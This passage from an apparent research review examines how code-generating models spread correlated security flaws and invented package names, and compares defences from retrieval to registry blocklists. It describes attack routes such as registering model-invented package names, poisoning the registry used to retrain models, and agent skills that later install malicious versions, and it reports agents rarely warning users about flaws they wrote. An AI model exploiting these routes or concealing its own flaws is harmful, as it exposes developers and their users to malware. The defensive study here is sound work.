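They then searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub for code with the same structure, ignoring differences in variable names. They checked 820 matches by hand and confirmed 117 vulnerabilities. Eight were copies from one tutorial. The others had the same pattern, but the programmers may have learned it elsewhere or written it independently.

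The 117 vulnerabilities amount to less than one per 500 projects. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only a few tutorials and missed any copy in which a programmer had inserted an extra line. All eight direct copies were in little-known projects. The 6,314 most popular projects had only two of the vulnerabilities. Unruh and colleagues attribute this to the popular projects' use of newer and safer ways to query a database.

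Shared packages produce the most complete overlap in flaws. In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell became public in Log4j, a package that many Java programs use to keep activity logs. It let attackers run their own code on servers around the world. The maintainers quickly published a fix, though they later had to publish more. But many organisations didn't know they were using Log4j, because another package had brought it in, so they had to find every copy before they could fix it.

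### An illustrative example with 1,000 applications

Suppose there are 1,000 applications, each with a 10% chance of a particular flaw. On average, 100 will have it, however correlated they are. Correlation changes how far the actual number is likely to be from 100. With n applications, a probability p and a pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the number of flawed applications is:

Var(N) = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

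The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this. If the flaws are independent, it is √90, or about 9.5, so the number of affected applications will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If ρ is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 134. Many flaws of this kind would then affect hardly any applications, and a few would affect several hundred.

| Pairwise correlation | Expected number flawed | Standard deviation | Expected number after finding one |
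|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 101 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 43 | 119 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 117 | 236 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 134 | 281 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |

The rows for 0.02 and 0.15 use the correlations from the anti-missile programs, only to give a sense of scale. Nobody has measured a pairwise correlation for security flaws across real applications.

An attacker who picked a flaw at random and wrote an exploit for it would reach 100 applications on average in every row. But attackers usually find a flaw in one application first and then look for others that have it. If the flaws are independent, the other applications are no more likely than before to have it, and the attacker can expect about 100 more victims. With a correlation of 0.2, each of the others has a 28% chance of having the flaw, so the attacker can expect about 280 more victims, nearly three times as many, for the same work in writing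 the exploit.

Attackers can also test a few applications for several flaws and drop the rare flaws before putting in more work. If one model's flaws recur as regularly as Kordonsky and colleagues found, attackers could do some of this testing in advance on applications they generate themselves.

The example assumes that the same exploit works on every flawed application. This may be true less often for human-written programs than for generated ones, since two people can make the same type of mistake in quite different code. Knight and Leveson found that one program with the angle mistake failed on 231 inputs, while another with the same mistake failed on only 37 of those inputs.

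### Whether models make the overlap worse

There are good reasons to expect code generation models to produce more correlated flaws than programmers copying code do. A few companies' models write most generated code, while about 22 million people use Stack Overflow. A programmer who copies an answer from the site sees the page, which may include a warning in the comments. The programmer also has to fit the code into the program. A model puts code straight into the program, sometimes without anyone reading it. A bad tutorial also spreads slowly, but a new version of a popular model can reach most of its users within days.

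Even when code has many authors, search engines and copying can concentrate people's choices almost as much as a single supplier can. Stack Overflow had millions of authors, but one snippet accounted for 92% of the affected Android apps.

Some evidence suggests that models' output is more uniform than people's. Improta and colleagues found that functions from their three models resembled each other in style and differed from the human ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which one model's code varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the prompt or adding randomness didn't restore the variety. But how similar programs look doesn't determine whether they have the same flaws.

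Kim and colleagues studied mistakes in multiple-choice answers rather than in code. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller set, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points. As models improve, using several suppliers may therefore give less protection than it appears to. The agents' anti-missile programs show a similar pattern, with few failures but a large overlap among them.

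But some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so people who got these questions wrong would presumably also agree more often than the 33% expected from random guessing. This is Eckhardt and Lee's point about difficulty again. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often people agree, so the 60% can't show whether models are more alike than people.

People had the same argument about operating systems. In 2003 the security expert Dan Geer and six co-authors warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, so a single attack could disable a large share of them at once, and they called for more variety. Critics replied that a few competing systems wouldn't stop attackers, who could write an attack for each, and that companies would have to learn, maintain and repair all of them. A common system also lets its supplier fix a flaw once and send the update to everyone.

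Geer's position has some mathematical support. If the 1,000 applications came from five equally popular models, with a correlation of 0.2 between applications from the same model and none between applications from different models, the standard deviation would fall from 134 to about 61. But the overlap between models from different companies suggests that the correlation across models isn't zero, so the real benefit would be smaller.

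The critics' point about repairs applies only partly to code models. A company can train its model to stop writing a flaw, which benefits everyone who uses the new version, whereas no one could correct all the tutorials on the web. But retraining doesn't repair code the model has already written.

Models also vary more than the word monoculture suggests. Kordonsky and colleagues found that a model often makes different mistakes when someone rewords the request. Two developers who ask a model for the same feature may well get different flaws, whereas 180,388 apps that contain the same copied snippet all have the same flaw.

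Whether models make flaws more correlated than they already were among human programmers probably depends on the type of flaw. Models clearly add avoidable correlation to passwords and secrets, which a careful programmer would create with a random generator. Programmers already often made the same common mistakes, such as SQL injection, and it isn't clear that models have increased this overlap.

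None of these studies had both people and models write many versions of the same security-sensitive programs and then measured how often each group's flaws coincided. The work on the anti-missile task comes closest, but it measured wrong answers instead of security flaws.

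## Defences against invented packages

A defence against invented packages can act when a model produces the name, when an attacker tries to register it, or when someone installs the package. Most published tests measure only whether the packages a model names exist, which is easy to check. But a package that exists may belong to an attacker or be unrelated to the task.

### Showing the model real names

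In their 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues also tested three defences on two open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B:

- Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant facts and adds them to the prompt. The researchers prepared 65,000 statements about the questions that popular Python packages could help answer, and gave the model the five closest to its task.
- Self-checking, in which the model judges whether each package it has named is valid. If it rejects any, it answers again without them, up to five times.
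- Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. The researchers used 560,000 answers from their main experiment, after filtering out the invented names.

The table gives the share of named packages that did not exist.

| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B (%) | CodeLlama 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 26.3 |
| Retrieval | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Self-checking | 13.0 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 10.3 |
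| All three | 2.4 | 9.3 |

Retrieval halved CodeLlama's rate but cut DeepSeek Coder's by only a quarter. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call any package valid.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval and self-checking on five open models with different prompts. Retrieval clearly helped only DeepSeek Coder. Self-checking lowered the rate of invented packages for all five models, by 10% to 40%, but CodeLlama then recommended only half as many packages.

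A model can have fairly good knowledge of a subject and still fail to identify the packages it has invented. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which answered a question about weather-forecasting tools with both real and invented packages.

Retrieval worked much better for skills than for packages. Yuan and colleagues tested it on four small open models by adding the names of the ten closest real skills to each prompt and telling the model to recommend only those. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The stricter instruction probably explains part of the difference, because the retrieved names in the package tests were only suggestions.

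Self-checking reduced the rate of invented skills only to 33.2%, mostly by making the models recommend nothing. When asked directly whether particular skills existed, seven models said no to about 90% of the names, real and invented alike.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval made the models safer but much less useful, because even the best-scoring model with retrieval named the right skill only 16% of the time. Their figures don't fully support the claim about usefulness. With retrieval, the two weaker models improved from 1.7% to 12.9% and from 2.2% to 15.4%, while the two better ones fell from 16.5% to 10.0% and from 20.7% to 16.0%. The average rose from about 10% to about 14%, and the models left fewer prompts unanswered.

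The scores are therefore low mainly because the task is hard. One catalogue alone lists more than 1.7 million skills, and the test accepted only the exact name of the skill behind each description, even if another skill would have done the same job.

The researchers also tried voting, in which software accepts a skill only if two model configurations name it independently. This removed 92.8% of the invented names but also 55% of the real ones. Voting can't catch a name that all the models invent.

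### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most in the 2025 study, but it damaged the models' coding ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, DeepSeek Coder's success rate fell from 51.4% to 25.3% and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Liu and colleagues report a much larger drop for the fine-tuned CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. They also found that both fine-tuned models often ignored formatting instructions.

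Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with a method they call adaptive unlearning. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a prompt and says which packages the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping all other text close to what the model would have written before.
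4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = 1.00 × L(real names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(all other text)

The penalties for real names and other text fall as the model gives those tokens a higher probability, while the penalty for invented names falls as the model gives them a lower probability. Each token counts towards only one of the three penalties, so the training never tries to both raise and lower the same token's probability.

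The researchers tested two DeepSeek Coder models. The rate of invented package names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in the 7B model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in the 16B model. The average score on four coding tests rose slightly for the 7B model, from 67.0% to 68.6%, but fell for the 16B model, from 77.4% to 73.2%. This is a much better balance between reducing invented names and preserving coding ability than fine-tuning achieved in 2025.

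The evidence is narrow, though, because the 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts. The test shows that the models didn't just memorise the wording, but not that they would do as well on a new task.

The changes also affected more than package names. In the 7B model, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of different kinds of answer had moved from the original. The shift was 1.42 for questions about packages and 0.99 for general instructions, but 0.08 for ordinary code.

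A more serious weakness is that the method relies on the registry to determine which packages are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the lookup in step 2 counts it as real, and training makes the model recommend it more often. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and warn that the process would not reveal it. Ordinary fine-tuning could have the same effect if the training examples included such a name.

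Churilov notes that people registered only about 1% of invented names within six months, so few labels would be wrong. But those few could include the names that attackers had chosen. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues recommend training only on a copy of the registry that someone has checked for such names. A copy from before the model's release would also help, since attackers could not yet have studied that model's answers.

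### Restricting names during generation

PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, leaves the model unchanged and restricts what it can write. By setting the probability of some tokens to zero, it rules out every package name that isn't on an approved list:

1. Before the model runs, PackMonitor turns the list into a map of all the character sequences that lead to an approved name. For PyPI's 706,618 names this takes about four seconds, and PackMonitor can then reuse the map.
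2. While the model writes, PackMonitor watches for the command `pip install` in a block of code. Until the command appears, the model writes freely.
3. After the command, PackMonitor checks every possible next token. A token is allowed only if an approved name starts with the text written so far plus that token.
4. PackMonitor sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and the model chooses from the rest.
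5. The model can end the name only once it matches an approved name in full. If another name follows on the same line, PackMonitor repeats the check.

Suppose the list contains only flask, flask-login and flask-mail. After writing "flask-", the model can continue with "login", "log" or "m", but not with "x". It can stop after "flask-login" but not after "flask-log".

In mathematical terms, let A be the set of allowed tokens and ℓ(v) the model's score for token v. The probability of an allowed token becomes:

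P(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), summed over all tokens u in A

Every other token has a probability of zero, so the model can't select it even at a high temperature.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five open models from 2023 and 2024. It reduced the share of recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero for all five models, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. The paper's text gives the longest delay as about 0.2 seconds, but its table shows 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama.

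HumanEval scores did not change at all. That is what one would expect, because PackMonitor does nothing until the model writes an install command.

The perfect score follows from the design, because PackMonitor allows only names on the list that the researchers used to decide whether a name was invented. The result shows that the software works as intended, but not that the packages are safe. The list was the whole PyPI index, so it would have included any malware on PyPI at the time.

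A listed package may also be the wrong one. PackMonitor can't revise the start of a name, so a model that begins with the wrong characters has to finish with a real package that shares them. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the resulting packages suited the task. A wrong but real package installs normally, without the error that an unregistered name would produce.

The tested version of PackMonitor also covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers. It doesn't check import statements, files that list a project's dependencies, or the work of coding agents. Models often name packages without writing an install command, so a developer could still find an invented name in the code and install it by hand. Only whoever runs the model can add PackMonitor, so users of a commercial model depend on its provider.

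Most of these defences have been tried only in Python, which may not be the hardest case. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often models invented packages in four languages. With no defence, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 12.6% of its packages in Python and 44.8% in Rust.

### Checking a package before installation

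Developers are often advised to check that a package exists before installing it, but this gives no protection once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the package then exists and the check passes. If nobody has registered the name, the check is unnecessary because the installation would fail anyway.

In August 2026, Raj and Sahu published a detector that first looks up each package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier then estimates from its name and public record whether it is suspicious. The detector flagged 179 names, counting repeats, and 90 of them existed on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have missed those 90.

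Raj and Sahu's own list suggests a more harmless explanation for many of these packages, which they describe as squatted names or poor imitations of well-known projects. One name, "pil", accounts for 36 of the 90 flags. Programmers load the popular image package Pillow with `import PIL`, so some or all of those flags may come from correct code. At least 54 of the 90 flags involve a name that programmers properly use to import a different package. The detector has a table for such cases but checks it only when a name is missing from PyPI. The study doesn't separate import statements from install commands or show that any of the packages was malicious.

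Even a harmless package with the wrong name can cause trouble. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up "haystack", one of the flagged names. On PyPI it is a tool for searching a computer's memory, last updated in 2017. The intended package is probably haystack-ai, a framework for AI applications.

Existence checks also raise false alarms. Schipper, a software developer, looked up the 34 different packages that his coding agents had proposed installing in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a program of his own that he had never published. Thirty-four names from one person can't establish a rate, but a company with many private packages would see such alarms often.

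A classifier can check more than whether a package exists, but the evidence that it catches attacks is weak. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) tested one on 1,734 pieces of generated Python. It uses details such as a package's age, number of releases and named author, and reports a probability instead of a yes or no. It raised ten flags that an existence check would not have raised, all for two real packages. Neither package was in a public malware database, and the researchers did not judge either to be malicious.

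Attackers could also adapt to a classifier like Raj and Sahu's, in which 82% of the signal comes from the number of maintainers and whether the package's record links to GitHub. An attacker can add a link in a minute. Such a tool is probably more useful for choosing packages for human review than for blocking them automatically.

### Limiting what gets installed

An organisation can let its developers and agents install only packages that someone has reviewed. This approved list blocks an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues consider it better than a list of everything in the registry, but still crude and in need of constant updating. A reviewer who approves any package that looks plausible may also let an attacker's package through. The studies of invented packages did not measure how well such lists work in practice.

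A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, so the project doesn't silently switch to a newer one. It usually also records a checksum that reveals any change to the package's contents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the security company SafeDep demonstrated the risk of silent switching. A skill can include a script that installs a package without specifying a version. When someone reviews the skill, the package may be harmless or may not exist yet. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, and the script installs it the next time it runs.

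No review of the skill could have found the malware, because the malware didn't exist yet. A lockfile would have blocked the later version with almost no effort. But a lockfile records whatever the developer or agent first installed, so if that was an attacker's package, later installs from the lockfile will include it too.

Waiting periods make an installer ignore versions that are only a few days old, which gives others time to find malware. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that GitHub's update tool Dependabot and several package managers, including npm, pnpm and uv, added this option in 2025 and 2026.

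A delay of even one day would have prevented the first installation in the llms.txt experiment, which is some indirect evidence for waiting periods. But an attacker who registers an invented name can leave a harmless package there until the waiting period is over. The delay helps only if someone notices a problem in the meantime. It also holds back improvements and, unless the tool exempts them, urgent security fixes.

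Blocking install scripts, as npm now does by default, only delays malicious code until someone uses the package. The delay gives a developer who notices the mistake time to remove the package, but it helps less with an agent that installs and runs code in one step.

An isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual machine, limits what malware can reach, but the malware can still steal any password or access key the agent has been given there. If the package becomes part of the finished program, it will also run on the company's servers and its customers' computers. Isolation is sensible for other reasons too, but none of the studies of invented packages measured how much harm it prevents.

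### What PyPI and npm do

Registries can protect everyone at once, including people who have never heard of invented packages. But neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new package before publishing it, according to Churilov.

PyPI relies mainly on its list of prohibited names and its similarity rules, which blocked most of the Python names that Churilov reported. It has no protected namespaces. npm protects its scopes, but this helps only if an invented name falls within a scope that someone already owns.

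Both registries remove malware once someone finds it. In the cases Churilov examined, npm then blocked the name with a placeholder. Thirteen of the npm names that the 2026 models suggested led to such placeholders. Ten of the suggested PyPI names had also hosted malware that PyPI had since removed. For those names, protection depends on whether PyPI also prohibits them, because models may keep recommending them for as long as the models are in use.

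Removing a package can't help anyone who has already installed it, and registries sometimes depend on users to notice a problem. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign that created 1,525 projects without any code. Many may have been named after commands from popular packages. PyPI's administrators first heard of the campaign from a user whose model, Claude Sonnet 4, had recommended a project that didn't exist. They blocked new accounts with email addresses from one provider. They found no malware but thought the campaign might be a rehearsal for an attack.

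Reporting a risky name can be difficult. When Churilov tried to report the JavaScript names to npm, its security address no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site pointed to a bug bounty programme that didn't suit such a list, so the names went to Socket instead.

Some volunteers have registered risky package names to keep attackers from taking them. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one reply pointed out that PyPI's administrators could prohibit the names instead. Another argued that invented names were the responsibility of the people using the models, not of PyPI. That view seems too narrow, because a registry can block a name for everyone at once, while each user would have to recognise it separately.

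A short blocklist of the universal names would remove a large share of the risk, but it would miss the rarer names, which made up more than half of the mentions in Churilov's test.

The results for skills are similar. In one test, Yuan and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, and the 500 most common invented names made up 57% of all invented recommendations. Repeating the prompts probably made that figure higher than it would be in ordinary use. They recommend reserving common invented names, and also having agents look up every skill in a trusted index and refuse any that isn't there.

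### The defences compared

| Defence | Stops | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Some invented packages; most invented skills when the model may use only retrieved names | Cases where the right name isn't retrieved | An up-to-date index and longer prompts |
| Self-checking | Some invented names | Names the model wrongly believes are real | Extra time and fewer recommendations |
| Fine-tuning | 61% to 84% of invented names in tests | The rest, and names attackers registered before training | Retraining and a loss of coding ability, severe in some tests |
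| Adaptive unlearning | 78% to 88% of invented names on reworded training tasks | Names attackers registered before training; new tasks are untested | Retraining and some loss of coding ability in the larger model |
| PackMonitor | Every unlisted name after `pip install` | Malicious or unsuitable packages on the list; names outside install commands | 7% to 28% more time, and control over how the model runs |
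| Existence check | Names nobody has registered | Every name an attacker has registered | False alarms about private packages and import names |
| Metadata classifier | Some registered names with unusual records | Attackers who make their records look normal | False alarms about small or old projects |
| Approved list | Anything nobody has reviewed | Malware that reviewers overlook | Constant review and slower access to new packages |
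| Lockfile | Unexpected changes after the first installation | A bad choice at the first installation | Very little |
| Waiting period | New malware that someone finds in time | Malicious packages that outlast the delay unnoticed | Later updates |
| Blocked install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when the package is used | Approving packages that need scripts |
| Isolated environment | Access to the rest of the computer | Theft of anything inside, and harm after release | Set-up work and limits on what an agent can do |
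| Prohibited or reserved names | Invented names the registry knows about or that resemble real ones | Most rare or new names | Staff time and fewer names for honest developers |
| Malware removal | Later installations from the registry | Installations before someone finds the malware | Continuous scanning and investigation |
| Protected namespaces | Invented names in a scope that someone owns | All other names | Owners have to claim a scope; PyPI has none |

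## Defences against insecure generated code

A defence can reduce the number of flaws, their correlation across programs, or both. Removing flaws that differ between programs reduces only the number, while removing a shared flaw also reduces how many programs an attacker can break into in the same way.

Nearly all published tests of defences only count flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues point out that existing defences mostly scan each program in isolation, which can't show whether a model repeats the same flaw across programs. Researchers therefore mostly have to infer how a defence affects correlation.

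### Security instructions in the prompt

The easiest defence is to ask the model for secure code. For *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues compared prompts that didn't mention security with prompts that added a general reminder to follow good security practice, and with prompts that gave specific instructions for avoiding every weakness the tests covered.

The general reminder clearly helped the three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), but the other models didn't improve significantly. The specific instructions produced the most secure programs for every model, though fewer programs worked. For some applications, such as a forum, a reminder changed the output from mostly insecure to almost entirely secure. The models could already write secure versions of these applications but didn't do so unprompted.

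To write specific instructions, a developer must already know which mistakes to expect. Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent could predict those mistakes itself. In SusVibes, where every prompt already included a general security reminder, they had Claude 4 Sonnet pick the likely weaknesses from a list before writing any code. Secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 out of 186, but working ones fell from 106 to 93. Telling the agent the correct weakness did little better, with 28 secure and 103 working solutions.

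The agent picked about seven weaknesses per task, although most tasks had only one, and still missed at least a third of the correct ones. Some insecure solutions became secure, but others that had been secure no longer worked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent focused on security may neglect the feature it is supposed to build.

Newer models seem to respond better to a general reminder. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that one substantially improved the security of new web applications written by GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

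Developers can store such reminders in an instruction file that the agent loads for every task. OpenSSF (2025) published a guide to writing these files, with sample text on topics such as database queries, passwords and error messages. It recommends copying only the relevant parts, because rules about attacks that can't happen may lead the model to write unnecessary or incorrect code. It also suggests asking the model to review its answer for problems and then improve it.

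OpenSSF's guide is based on expert opinion and published research, but research findings differ on whether it helps to tell a model to act as a security expert. OpenSSF advises against it because in some experiments it didn't help or made the code worse. However, Surikov cites a benchmark in which a security-minded persona reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%.

Some of the sample text also contains instructions that models can't follow reliably. One instruction is to avoid adding hallucinated packages, which models often can't recognise. Another is to "run or simulate" scanners, but a simulated scan only gives the model's guess at what a scanner would find.

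Few projects use security instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 agent instruction files, 14.8% of which had any security content. The other projects rely on the model's default behaviour.

A widely copied instruction file could make the safe version of a piece of code standard in many projects, but it could also spread its own mistakes. OpenSSF's sample file recommends the C function `strncpy` as a safer way to copy text. If the text fills the available space, `strncpy` doesn't mark where the text ends, and the program may later read past the end. There is no evidence that the file has caused this flaw, but a model that followed the advice without adding the missing mark would write the same flaw in every project that used the file.

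### Insecure code in the same project

Earlier studies disagreed on whether models imitate the insecure code around them. Sun and colleagues provide much better evidence on current agents. They took 20 known memory flaws from five real C and C++ projects, deleted the flawed code, and asked agents to write the missing code. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

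All five models wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. A solution counted as secure if the project could be built and one known attack failed, so some solutions counted as secure may have other flaws or not work properly.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications in a folder that contained unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, insecure applications lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. These effects were smaller, probably because the agents did not need to read the existing code.

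A general security reminder helped in the real projects but didn't eliminate the effect of nearby insecure code. With the reminder, 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were secure next to secure code, compared with 68% next to insecure code. Warning the agents not to copy bugs also narrowed the gap. The common instruction to follow the project's existing style widened it for all five models.

If half of all projects contain the insecure examples, the reminder cuts GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate of insecure solutions from 33.5% to 16%. By the formula given two sections earlier, the pairwise correlation between solutions written in the same kind of project falls from about 0.27 to 0.19. The reminder therefore roughly halves the rate of insecure solutions but reduces this source of correlation by less than a third. These estimates are rough because they assume an even split between projects and rest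 on only 20 tasks.

### Training models to write secure code

A model's developer can make secure code more likely without relying on each user's prompt. In *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), He and Vechev introduced SVEN, an early method that leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers to steer it towards secure code. In their tests, SVEN raised one small model's share of secure programs from 59% to 92%. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), by He, Vero and colleagues, describes SafeCoder, which mixes security examples into the ordinary training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

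Early evaluations, such as SVEN's, measured security separately from whether the code worked. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and Chen (2024) found that SVEN's approach made generated code more secure but less likely to work.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a complete coding agent and tested both qualities together. They first trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, on examples of four kinds of task: ordinary coding, coding with a security hint, listing a feature's security risks, and writing security tests. They included the last two because a less secure agent had planned and tested for the relevant risks less than half as often as a more secure one.

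Training only on examples of secure solutions raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 18% to 28% on new web applications, but lowered it from 13% to 9% on changes to existing projects. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to imitate the working code without learning to look for risks. With training on all four kinds of task, the share was 32% on new applications and 13% on changes to existing projects.

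They then continued the training in two different ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a solution that only worked earned 0.5 points and one that was also secure earned 1. The agent tried each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight attempts work but have the same flaw, they all earn 0.5, so the agent has nothing to learn from and the method discards the group. The method therefore works best on flaws that the agent sometimes avoids, and it can fail to remove a flaw that the agent writes every time. Separate users are most likely to share the flaws that the agent writes every time, so this kind of training could reduce the number of flaws while making the remaining ones more correlated. The researchers did not measure this.

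The second method avoids the problem by giving a copy of the model a hint that describes the likely weakness, then training the agent to make choices closer to the copy's. The agent learns from every attempt, even when all eight fail.

Both methods also helped with types of weakness that were absent from the training data. On 78 such tasks from SusVibes, the number of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 6 to 15 with hints and to 12 with reinforcement learning. With hints, the number of working solutions rose from 16 to 30, and the share of these that were secure rose from 38% to 50%. Much of the security gain from hints therefore came from the agent completing more tasks.

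It remains an open question whether security lags behind because models are rewarded only for working code. SecureVibe comes close to testing this, but Wang, Peng and colleagues did not train a comparison model with functional rewards only.

Recent commercial models have improved slowly on tasks of this kind. In Endor Labs' extended version of SusVibes, OpenAI's Codex agent produced working and secure solutions for 21.8% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 23.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With each model, about a third of its working solutions were secure. Anthropic's Fable 5 in Cursor had the best result, at 29.1% of tasks.

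### One repair loop in detail

Software can also scan a model's code and send the findings back for repair. Surikov built such a loop for Python and tested it with four Claude models on 26 prompts:

1. Claude writes a program.
2. The static-analysis tools CodeQL and Bandit scan it, while a second copy of the same Claude model reviews it.
3. The software adds background to the reviewer's findings, including known attack techniques, past vulnerabilities of the same type and advice on safe Python.
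4. The first copy of Claude receives its program and the reviewer's findings, and rewrites the code. In a second version of the loop, it also receives the scanners' findings.
5. CodeQL and Bandit scan the new program.

Surikov ran each version ten times per model, for 2,080 first drafts. The table shows the average number of scanner findings per program and the share of programs with none.

| Model | Findings before repair | After repair from the review | After repair from the review and scans | Clean before (%) | Clean after both (%) |
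|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 30.6 | 67.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 54.4 | 69.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 46.9 | 75.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 34.8 | 65.4 |

Findings fell by 42% overall with the review alone and by 57% with the scans added. The 42% is the better measure of security, because with the scans Claude had already seen the findings of the tools that would check its repair. For Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts, the review alone removed only 9% of findings.

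Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding that the first draft didn't have. A further scan catches these new problems, but another round of repair may introduce more. Wu and colleagues cite research in which repeated rounds of refinement made code less secure.

Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked. A repair that deleted the risky feature would have counted as a success, and both BaxBench and SusVibes show that trying to make code more secure can break it. Nobody checked the findings by hand, so some repairs may have changed code that was already safe. The study also did not include a comparison in which Claude rewrote its code without any findings.

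The results suggest that the flaws remaining after repair with the scans are concentrated in the same tasks. About 69% of the repaired programs were clean. If every prompt had the same chance of ending up clean, repeated runs of a prompt would give its most common result about 71% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. Some prompts therefore ended up clean in nearly every run, while others kept failing. Surikov doesn't report the equivalent figure for first drafts, so it isn't clear whether the loop reduced or increased this concentration.

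A widely used loop of scanning and repair could also make the remaining flaws more alike, because it would remove the flaws the scanner detects from every user's code and leave the ones it misses. Security tests that attack the running program can catch some of the flaws that scanners miss, but someone has to write them.

### Review by people and by other models

Human reviewers can consider things that a scanner can't, such as who should be allowed to see an invoice. But none of the studies discussed here measured how many security flaws people catch in generated code. Surikov cites a report warning that developers trust such code too much and skip careful review. Many pull requests from agents are also merged without anyone but their author reading them.

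Tests usually measure a reviewer's accuracy on a mixture of flaws, but in practice a reviewer sees only the flaws that the author failed to avoid. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of SQL injection and cross-site scripting flaws, and a reviewer finds every SQL injection and no cross-site scripting. Its accuracy is 50%. If the author never writes SQL injection but often writes cross-site scripting, this reviewer removes nothing. In general:

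P(flaw remains) = P(author writes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the author wrote it)

A reviewer that shares the author's blind spots is likely to miss the flaws the author writes. The remaining flaws are also correlated, because every program from the same author and reviewer is likely to have them.

Models can often recognise mistakes in their own code when asked to review it. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written in C and C++ projects. The agents identified the specific flaw in 70% of cases on average. When asked why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 77% of the time.

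The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three models never did. A separate review step should therefore catch many flaws, even if the same model does it. The 70% covers only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms. The researchers also did not ask the agents to repair the code.

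Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model reviews work better than the model that wrote it. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google looked for the errors. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

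That could be because GPT-5.4 misses different flaws or because it is a better reviewer overall. The mixed pair did not find significantly more flaws than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude despite coming from another company. But two reviews by the same model overlapped more (52%) than reviews by different models (37% to 46%), which suggests that using different models helps a little.

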